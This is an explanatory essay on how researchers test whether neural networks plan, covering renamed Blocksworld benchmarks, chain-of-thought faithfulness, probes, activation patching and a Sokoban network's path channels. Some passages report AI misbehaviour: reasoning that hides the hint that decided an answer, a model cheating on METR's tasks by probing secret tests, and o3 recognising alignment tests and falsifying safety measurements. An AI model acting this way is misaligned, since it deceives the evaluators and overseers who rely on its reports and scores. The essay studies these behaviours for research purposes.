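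A more practical reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the person makes only twenty remarks in the hour and chooses each from 10,000 possibilities. That gives 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Sokoban has fewer possible positions, but still far too many for the network to store. On a single pattern of walls with 30 open squares, there are about 20 billion ways to place four boxes, four targets and the player, while the network has only 1.29 million weights to cover all patterns of walls.

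This reply doesn't make a purely behavioural definition of planning adequate, because Block needs only a machine that is possible in principle, and he anticipated the objection that this sense of "possible" is strange. The size of the table matters more when behaviour is used as evidence of planning. A small network that plays well on thousands of new levels can't be looking up each position, so it must use a method that applies to many positions. That method could be predicting the results of pushes, but it could also be a heuristic such as the corridor rule.

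### What competence at many goals requires

A system that can pursue many different goals is less able to rely on shortcuts than one with a single fixed goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a transition model, and that anyone who can query its choices can recover this model. They were testing the view, which they trace to Brooks, that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

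The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent can see the whole state. It takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action, always the same one for the same input. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far the agent can fall short.

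The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how likely a slippery step is to succeed. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways, and with its first action it must bet either that the step will succeed at most *k* times in 100 attempts or that it will succeed more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. If it changes its bet when *k* is around 70, its choices imply a probability of about 0.7. We don't need to watch it take the step or look at its activations.

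If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 when the agent can handle goals with 50 sub-goals, and about 0.02 when it can handle 1,000. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it succeeds at a fixed fraction of the best possible rate on long enough goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With 50 sub-goals and a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, the error could be nearly 0.007, about seven times the transition's probability. So a very capable agent can still know almost nothing about an unlikely accident.

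The recovery procedure needs goals that extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only has to meet goals on its next step can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They then tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's condition, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

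This is much stronger than inferring a model from a good score, and it explains why outcome devaluation is a good test. Changing what a rat wants, without giving it new experience of the levers, shows whether it knows what each lever leads to. The theorem relies on the same kind of test, but with a large set of goals. The reward-as-cue agent would fail such a test because it cannot respond to an instruction such as "go to *b*, whether or not there is a reward".

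However, the theorem does not cover the Sokoban network, because that network has only one goal and because some Sokoban pushes can't be undone, which violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees everything relevant, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove this assumption.

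Where the theorem does apply, it shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a transition model. Richens and colleagues note that it does not show what the agent uses this information for. An agent could have the information and still not plan. If Block's table also had an entry for every goal as well as every position, in an environment that meets the assumptions, it would satisfy the theorem. The either-or questions would recover an accurate transition model from its entries, even though the machine only looks up its next move.

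## What do language models' test scores and written reasoning show about planning?

A language model might produce a correct plan without working out what any action does. Its training text includes many puzzles with their solutions, so it could repeat phrases that usually go together. This shortcut is more plausible than a lookup table like Block's, which no language model is large enough to hold. Researchers test for the shortcut without looking inside the model, by changing a puzzle's wording but not its logic.

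### Blocksworld under other names

Blocksworld is a traditional test for planning programs. The task is to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table to match a goal, moving one block at a time and never lifting a block that has another on top. In an example from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), the orange block is on the blue one, and the goal is to have blue on orange. The solution takes four actions: unstack orange from blue, put orange down, pick up blue, and stack blue on orange.

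*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of such tests for language models. A prompt gives the rules, the starting position and the goal, and the model replies with a list of actions. A separate program checks whether every action is legal and the plan reaches the goal. One version, Mystery Blocksworld, renames the actions and relations, so "pick up" might become "attack", and one object "craves" another instead of sitting on top of it. Another version uses random strings as the names.

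The renamed prompt still specifies what each action requires and changes, so the new names make no difference to a conventional planning program. If a language model does much worse on this prompt, its earlier success must have depended partly on the familiar words. *PlanBench* took such a drop as a sign that the model had been matching patterns rather than reasoning.

The first results were poor. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 one worked example and then 600 Blocksworld problems. It solved 34% of them with the ordinary names, 4% when misleading words replaced those names, and 2% when random strings did. With misleading words, a worked example that tracked the position after every action raised the score to only 9%. An older model's accuracy fell on problems it had previously solved when the researchers swapped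 the worked example for a different one, which suggests that it was copying patterns from the prompt.

By September 2024, the best ordinary language model tested in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) solved 62.6% of the problems, but scores on the renamed version were still poor. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that one of the first, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% when the names were replaced with misleading words, and 37.3% when they were replaced with random strings. These problems are small, with three to five blocks and solutions of two to sixteen actions.

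### Newer models lose less

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and later added models from 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Sokoban and Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no outside tools. For the renamed version, they replaced all names with random strings.

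| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer problems when the names changed, while GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and GPT-4.1 solved none. So the near-total failure of earlier models no longer fairly describes what language models can do.

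Random names don't guarantee that a problem is unfamiliar, though. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain from its structure, for example from rules about pushing boxes around a grid. Corrêa and colleagues saw this consistently in four domains and never in the other four. With random names, the model solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained the high score, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

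*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of a sample of Mystery Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. But GPT-5.4 solved only 49.3% of the problems in a delivery domain that kept its ordinary names, so the renaming in Mystery Blocksworld can't be the whole reason for its low scores. Across four sets of PlanBench problems, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6%. It seems unlikely that the newer model plans that much worse, so the settings or the grading may explain some of the gap. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with a reference plan, which risks rejecting valid plans that differ from the reference. Each test also used only 50 problems, repeated three times.

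### What a drop shows, and what its absence would show

To solve a renamed problem, a model has to learn what the new words mean and find a plan. It gets the same score whichever of these it fails at.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) partly separated the two by giving an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B, the same 300 four-block puzzles under 15 sets of names. The model solved 96% with the ordinary names and between 5% and 47% with the others, although the puzzles' logic was the same. It did worst when the replacement words had their own logic, as "plant" and "harvest" do, and better when the words had little to do with each other. With random strings, it identified the puzzles as Blocksworld and wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000.

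The misleading words seem to cause part of the difficulty. Accuracy rose slightly when Kharlapenko and colleagues added random noise to the early-layer activations for those words. It also rose when they took activations from late in successful solutions, after the model had inferred what the words meant, and inserted them early in new attempts. A drop in accuracy after renaming therefore shows that a model depends on familiar words, but not that it can't plan once it has inferred what the actions mean.

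If a model's score doesn't drop at all when the words in a problem are replaced, familiar words can't explain its success. The model could still be using heuristics that refer to the problem's structure. The corridor rule in Sokoban, for example, is about walls and boxes, and would work equally well if the boxes were called something else.

An especially good rule of this kind for Blocksworld is to put every block on the table, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. It solves any ordinary Blocksworld problem, however many blocks there are, without any need to compare alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used exactly this strategy. The resulting plan may contain hundreds of actions, all legal, but its length is weak evidence of how much the model searched. GPT-5's longest valid plan, with 1,729 actions, was for an elevator that carries passengers to their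 floors, a task that also consists largely of repeating the same few steps.

The Blocksworld rule wastes moves, so requiring the shortest plan would exclude it. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that conventional programs remain far ahead at finding the shortest one. Sokoban is also a better test than Blocksworld because no known rule solves every level. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems with ordinary names and 14 with random names, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini's result suggests planning more strongly than a high Blocksworld score does, though a large stock of good Sokoban heuristics might also solve a third of the levels.

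### Written reasoning as part of the computation

Reasoning models also write a chain of thought, text that looks like a record of how they chose a plan. It may contain a sequence of actions, a note that the third one is illegal, and a new attempt that starts from the second.

Written reasoning can help a language model reach its answer. The model does a limited amount of computation in each forward pass, but each token it writes becomes part of the input to every later pass. If it writes "the blue block is now clear", it can use that result a thousand tokens later without deriving it again. A model that writes down a plan, derives its consequences in writing and changes its answer because of them meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning.

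It makes no difference that the model learned step-by-step reasoning by imitating people. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating such reasoning is a kind of reasoning because it can produce new information. Guez and colleagues' question about a perfect imitator of a planning program is easier to answer when the model writes out its steps, because an experimenter can change them and see whether the model's final answer changes.

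A model's written reasoning may not be what determined its answer. Its activations could determine an action before it writes a comparison of three options that ends with that action, and the text would still look like search. Many researchers nevertheless treat a chain of thought as an explanation of the model's answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to make models interpretable.

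### Reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. Nobody can check this just by reading the text, so experimenters usually add something to the prompt that might influence the answer and see whether the chain of thought mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

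*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed its answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time, the highest. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, at 35.5%. A model's training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

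These percentages depend on how the responses are classified. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on whether the judge reads the reasoning or only the final answer. In a similar experiment, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 55.4% of responses influenced by a hint mentioned it in the reasoning but not in the final answer shown to the user. Another 11.8% mentioned it in neither.

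*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an incomplete account is not necessarily false. That is reasonable if the written steps also contributed to the answer. But the omission can be serious for someone trying to find out whether a model planned. If a hint fixed the choice of route and the text describes only a careful comparison of routes, the reader will credit the model with a search that didn't determine the choice.

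### Tasks that are too hard without writing

In these experiments, a model can read a hint such as "the answer is B" and answer B in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. But it may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing down intermediate results.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems too hard for them to solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decipher, such as an email saying that the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. The researchers also measured how often each model could decipher each clue without writing out any reasoning. If it gave the right answer at most 1% of the time, they classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

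METR examined 21,272 runs with such clues and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. Doing either was enough for the reasoning to count as faithful, which is a looser standard than the one in the hint experiments. For example, suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR's standard counts this reasoning as faithful because it shows the whole calculation, even though the model invented the dream. When judges required an explicit mention of the clue, the models often failed, even with difficult clues.

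A second language model read each problem, chain of thought and answer, without seeing the clue, and judged whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases in which a clue was used and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the others. METR had to prompt the models to rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention clues more. However, the results held up when METR tried prompts meant to make the models hide their reasoning. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

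A chain of thought is therefore most informative about planning when a problem requires the model to keep track of many positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more on Corrêa and colleagues' renamed problems than on the ordinary ones, and its text is probably a good guide to the strategy it used on the renamed ones. A chain of thought reveals much less about a choice that takes only a few steps of foresight, because a model may make that choice entirely in its activations.

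### Scores that depend on the treatment of cheating

A program can check every action in a written plan, but tests of longer practical tasks usually check only the end result, which a model may reach in a way the designers didn't intend.

METR summarises a model's performance on its software tasks as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model put hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

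METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The figures differ this much even though the model's actions were the same in all three calculations. Finding the secret tests may have taken some planning, perhaps more than the task did. But the aim of that planning was a high score, and it is weak evidence of whether the model could have built the software.

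### Tests that a model recognises

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities. This part included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. When researchers gave such tests to successive versions of the model, the share of responses whose reasoning identified an alignment test still rose from 2% to 20.6%. This reasoning also affected how often the model misbehaved.

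The model never made the same kind of remark on tests of ability, so this result gives no direct reason to distrust scores on Blocksworld. However, broader reasoning about how a task would be graded increased on both kinds of test. The model may also have recognised more tests than the researchers counted, because they could count only what it wrote.

In one test, the model has to record measurements that exceed a safety limit and is under pressure to falsify them. At the end of the ability training, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of runs, and it reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9%. By the time OpenAI released the model, those figures had fallen to 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or learned to stop writing about the graders. Either would improve the test results in the same way, but the two could lead to very different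 behaviour when the model sees no sign of oversight.

A model could avoid misconduct without planning, either because it works out that the misconduct would be caught or because it follows a learned rule to be careful when a situation looks like a test.

### What a good test still establishes

Someone who cares mainly about ability can fairly say that much of this doesn't matter. A model that produces a valid plan for a new problem with hundreds of actions can solve that problem, however it produced the plan. A delivery company deciding whether to use the model would learn more from its results on a thousand realistic delivery problems than from a theory of its activations.

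This seems right if the test is well designed. Corrêa and colleagues avoided several common faults by generating new problems, checking every plan with a reliable program and comparing the models with conventional planners. The models had no tools for finding an answer key and could pass only by writing a valid plan. Passing such a test is direct evidence that a model can solve problems of that kind, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because the names used in the problem, the prompt or the model's settings may have caused the failure.

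Testers can also look at how a model fails. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and used AI tools to compare it with the models' written reasoning. People then checked the findings. Unlike a score, this comparison can show whether a model misunderstood the rules or understood them and chose badly.

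Tests could go further by changing the rules instead of the names. Suppose the Blocksworld table has room for only three stacks. A model that always starts by putting every block on the table will soon attempt an illegal move, while one that works out the consequences of its moves can look for a different plan. But a model might also have learned a rule for crowded tables, just as it might have learned one for the reversals in the two-step task.

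## What internal evidence would show that a network plans?

Whenever testers change a puzzle, a network may already have learned a rule that covers the change. But a network that plans must represent its plan somewhere before it acts, so researchers can look for the plan in its activations. They can fairly easily find activations that match the network's later moves. It is harder to show that the network uses those activations to choose its moves, and harder still to show that it produced them by working out the consequences of possible moves.

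### Reading future moves from the activations

Researchers usually start with a probe, a simple model trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Probes became popular in the 2010s for testing, for example, whether activations encode a sentence's length or grammar (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

To find out whether the Sokoban network represents its future pushes, Bush and colleagues recorded its activations while it played 3,000 levels. After each level, they labelled every square at every step with the direction in which the network next pushed a box off it, or with "never" if it didn't. They then trained probes to predict a square's label from one layer's 32 activations for that square.

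These probes are linear. For each label *k*, a probe has a list of weights *w*ₖ. It multiplies each activation in the list *g* by the matching weight and adds up the results:

*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*

The probe predicts the label with the highest total. With five labels and 32 activations, it has only 160 weights, so it can hardly memorise thousands of levels. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the network never pushes a box off most squares. If 90% of the labels were "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would be right 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each label on both misses and false alarms, then averaged the five scores equally.

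A probe may score well because it computes the answer itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover anything that is computable from the input. A Sokoban solution is computable from the board, so a large enough probe could in principle solve the level. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. If it had done equally well, they would have had no evidence that the network had computed anything.

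A weakness of that comparison is that a raw-board probe for one square uses only that square's contents, while the network's activations there already combine information from the squares around it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a stricter comparison, in which researchers train the probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy also mixes information from different squares, but it has not been trained on the game.

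Researchers can also test the probe on meaningless labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gave each word a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising. One probe identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy but also got 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech but only 71.2% on the random labels, so its success on parts of speech is better evidence about the network.

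Even a well-controlled probe can read future actions from a network that has no plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After the model writes 6, a probe could probably read 8, 10 and 12 from its activations because those numbers all follow from the 6, even though the model needs only a rule for adding two.

The greedy Sokoban rule creates the same problem. If a network always pushes a box straight to the nearest target, the positions of the box and the target determine the whole route, so a probe could read out a "plan" that the network never formed. Taufeeque and colleagues trained and tested their probes on hard levels that greedy play can't solve. A more elaborate rule could still make the moves predictable, but a linear probe can do little calculation, so it becomes less plausible that the probe is working out the route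 itself as routes get longer and more winding.

A network may represent something that has no effect on what it does. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared language models trained on ordinary data with models trained on data in which a linguistic property didn't help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. A probe that finds nothing doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

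### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses the information, an experimenter can change it and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. The probe's weights show which way to change the activations. Let *h* be the list of activations and *p* the probe's weights for "up", so that *h*·*p* is the probe's reading for "up". Taufeeque and colleagues choose a target reading *a* and make the smallest edit that reaches it:

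*h*′ = *h* + *p* max(0, *a* − *h*·*p*) / ‖*p*‖²

Here *h*′ is the edited list and ‖*p*‖² is the sum of the squares of the weights in *p*. Suppose *h*·*p* = 2, *a* = 10 and ‖*p*‖² = 4. The multiplier is (10 − 2)/4 = 2, so the edit adds 2*p* to the activations. This raises the reading by 2 × 4 = 8, from 2 to the target of 10. If the reading were already 10 or more, the formula would change nothing. The edit is the smallest that reaches the target because it moves the activations only along *p*, and any movement at right angles to *p* would change them without affecting the reading.

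Taufeeque and colleagues also set the readings for the other directions to zero. Bush and colleagues used a simpler edit that adds *p* once, whatever the reading is, which in this example would raise it from 2 to 6. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed their more precise edit to see effects on hard levels.

A large edit can make the network move at random, so a change in behaviour means little unless it is the change the edit was meant to produce. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to favour the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network finished the level by the long route. They also made edits with random vectors of similar size. In one kind of level, these sent the player along the long route about 30% of the time, so the real edit's success rate would be hard to interpret without this comparison.

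An edit can fail even if the network plans. Editing one square leaves the activations for other squares unchanged, and these may still represent the old plan. A network that evaluates its plans might also reject an edit that would trap a box. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore reported a second, more generous score, which counts an edit as effective if the experimenter can redirect the box in at least one of the three other directions without obviously trapping it.

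An edit that successfully changes a network's behaviour may have changed only its next move. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues divided the network's memory into channels, each of which holds one number for every square. Their edits worked best, 99.7% of the time, on channels that represent only the next move. A network without a plan could also have such channels, since any network that acts must encode its next action. It would be better evidence of planning if editing the network's representation of a step several moves ahead made it change its route to include that step.

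### Copying and removing activations

Activation patching is an intervention that doesn't need a probe. The experimenter runs a network on two inputs, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue.

Suppose a network avoids the greedy push on the corridor level but makes it on a version without the far box, where the push does no harm. If the experimenter copies activations from the original level into the run on the altered one and the network now avoids the push, those activations were sufficient to prevent it. If copying in the other direction makes the network push on the original level, the activations that were replaced were necessary for avoiding the mistake. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first test denoising and the second noising. The tests can disagree if the network stores the same information in two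 places, because either one would be sufficient to prevent the push, but replacing only one may change nothing.

Patching shows where the decisive information is, but not what it represents. In the corridor example, the copied activations might encode a prediction that the player will get stuck behind the first box. Or they might encode only that there is another box beyond the corridor, which is enough to apply the corridor rule.

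However, patching can show that a network makes little use of information a probe can read. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes an experiment in which language models were given the opening sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. For some of the models, a probe could often tell from the activations at the end of the prompt which of four animals the model would write. The experimenters then replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models wrote that other animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept their original one. The choice mostly didn't depend on the information the probe could read at the last token, though it may have depended on information at earlier tokens. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a similar gap between what a probe could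 read and what the model used in most of the models they tested on rhyming poems. They point out that a model may gather information about a rhyme at the end of a line without using it from that position.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of altering the input and measuring the effect can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Some alterations seem to push the model out of distribution, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works.

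Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with one from another run, most simply by setting the component's activations to zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software tools for this kind of work, warns that zeros are out-of-distribution by construction. The network may then fail because of the unfamiliar values rather than because it lacks the information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a more selective method, which removes information about one property and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

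Taufeeque and colleagues found a way to remove a plan from the Sokoban network's memory while disturbing little else. Before each step, they set chosen channels to zero, then let the network recompute them from the current board. These channels could still respond to the present situation but couldn't carry a plan over from earlier steps. Removing more channels usually does more harm, so the researchers compared groups of equal size. The network solved far fewer levels without the channels that seemed to hold its plan. This shows that it needs information from earlier steps, but a complicated heuristic might need some too.

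### Tracing the computation

To rule out a heuristic, researchers need to know how a network arrives at the information that guides its moves. In language models this is difficult, because a single unit of a layer often responds to several unrelated things. One solution is a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to imitate part of a layer using many more units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. It takes the layer's input *h* and computes

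*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) and *y* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

where *z* is the list of feature activations, *f* is a simple non-linear function, and *y* is the transcoder's estimate of the layer's output. Training sets the weights *W* and constants *b*. It rewards accurate estimates and keeps most of *z* at zero. The transcoders behind *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely.

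Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* how to connect such features into a diagram of a model's computation. They replace parts of the model with transcoders and, for a single prompt, add back the transcoders' errors. They also hold the model's attention fixed, which determines how information moves between tokens. One feature's effect on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. If a feature for "accountant" has an activation of 3 and its connection to a feature for "an" has a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the input of the "an" feature. The resulting diagram, called a feature circuit or attribution graph, can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of its nodes, and the pruned diagram still accounts for about 80% as much of the behaviour as the full one.

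Such a diagram shows the steps by which a substitute for the model chose a word, and these may differ from the model's own steps. The substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on the chosen prompt only because the researchers have corrected its errors. Without these corrections, the best substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected substitute to an approximation of a curve near one point, which becomes less accurate further from that point.

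Researchers test a diagram of a model's computation by changing features in the model itself and checking whether later features and the output respond as the diagram predicts. These responses usually match the prediction. The diagram shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. If a model chose between two plans by attending to one of them, the diagram would leave out that choice.

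An explanation of this kind is valid for one prompt. On another prompt, different features may be active, and the model may reach the same kind of answer in a different way. The weights, however, are the same for every input, so an explanation based on them can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The Sokoban network uses the same small grids of weights at every square, so a grid that passes activation from a square to its right-hand neighbour does so everywhere on every level. Taufeeque and colleagues could check this by reading the weights.

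Knowing a weight doesn't tell us what the network will do on every input, because the weight's effect depends on which activations the input produces. The explanation may also be incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the network's 96 channels, and these might matter more on an unfamiliar level. Weights are harder to interpret in language models. Ameisen and colleagues found that the weights connecting features were often less clear than the diagrams for single prompts, because many connections interfere with one another. They did, however, use the weights to explain how a model adds small numbers.

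### Two standards of proof

Bush and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence in a three-step procedure:

1. Choose concepts that would be useful for planning and use probes to check that the network represents them.
2. Watch these representations while the network is deciding, looking for plans that form, meet an obstacle and change.
3. Edit the representations and confirm that the network's behaviour changes to match.

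These steps correspond to their three conditions for planning. The second step, which tests whether the network evaluates its plans, is the hardest to judge. Bush and colleagues relied mainly on examples in which the network seemed to sketch a route, find it blocked and replace it. They call this evidence qualitative and support it with measurements showing that the plans become more accurate when the network has extra time to compute. A changed route doesn't prove the network predicted a bad outcome, since information about a distant wall may have arrived late.

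Taufeeque and colleagues set a narrower standard, a "causally represented plan". Let *z*ₜ be the network's activations at time *t*, *s*ₖ a possible state of the game at some later time *k*, and *a*ₖ the action the network takes then. A simple model *m*, such as a linear probe, must be able to predict the action from the first two:

*a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) for *k* > *t*

Internal evidence that a network plans has to meet two requirements. First, the network's activations *z*ₜ must contain something like "if the box reaches this square, push it right" before the box gets there, so that a function *m* can predict the later action from them. The prediction only has to be accurate on average. Second, the activations must cause the action. If an experimenter edits *z*ₜ so that *m* predicts a different action, the network must later take that action.

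The counting model would probably meet the first requirement, since a probe can predict its later outputs. Whether it meets the second depends on what the probe detects. The model would fail the second requirement if an experimenter changed the activations so that the probe read 14 instead of 12, but the model still added two to the last number it had written.

A network could satisfy this definition without planning. If it recalled a memorised solution to the corridor level, a probe could read the moves and an edit could change them. Bush and colleagues intend their second step to exclude this case.

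### What search would add

A network could pass both the probing and editing tests without searching. If it only repaired a single route when that route was blocked, researchers could still track the changing route with a probe and redirect it with edits, even though the network never compared two routes.

To show that a network searches, investigators would need to find competing plans in its activations, a value for each plan, and a mechanism that uses the values to choose a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search doesn't require the plans to be complete.

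Suppose a level has two routes and the network normally takes route A. If the network searches, a wall near the far end of A should lower the value it computes for A and make it switch to B. The investigator could then remove the wall and edit only the values, so that B's is higher. The network should again take B, even though the routes are the same as at the start. If it did so on many kinds of level, that would be strong evidence for search.

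Finding two plans at once wouldn't be enough to show that a network plans, because two heuristics might each produce a signal for a different route, with the stronger signal suppressing the weaker. The strength of a signal counts as a value only if it depends on where the route leads, which is why the wall should be near the far end of the route. A network could also search by considering one plan after another, so an investigator who looked at a single moment would find only one.

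Taufeeque and colleagues first used a linear probe to look for the values of plans and didn't find them. That is weak evidence against search, because the network might store the values in a form that a linear probe can't detect. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they later reported activations that behave partly like values and help select between conflicting routes.

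## How does the Sokoban network build its plan, and is that search?

Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to read the Sokoban network's future pushes from its activations, and they could often redirect its boxes by editing those activations. Neither method explains how the network finds a route. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network's weights in *Interpreting learned search*, which they later revised and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Their explanation is partial, but it covers how the network extends routes, abandons dead ends and chooses between alternatives.

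### Path channels

The network's memory has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. Each channel has an activation for every square of the board. A path channel marks where a box or the player will move in a particular direction. For example, a strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the network will probably push it right.

A route is a series of these marks. A route that pushes a box two squares down and then two squares right has "down" marks on the box's starting square and the square below it, then "right" marks on the square where the box turns and the square to the right of that.

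| Channels | Number | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Player movement | 10 | The player's future moves in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future movement in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The player's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly the targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The first three rows make up the 59 path channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves about ten to fifty ahead. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may pass through the same square in different directions. A short-term channel then holds the first box's direction while a long-term channel holds the second's. Once the first box has passed through, the short-term channel for its direction stops blocking the second direction, which moves into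 a short-term channel.

### One box with two equal routes

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrate the process on a level where a box has two equally good routes to a target. The level below also has two such routes and uses the same symbols as before.

```
########
#@     #
# $    #
#  ##  #
#  ##  #
#    . #
########
```

The player can push the box down three squares and then right three, or right three and then down three. Both solutions take nine moves.

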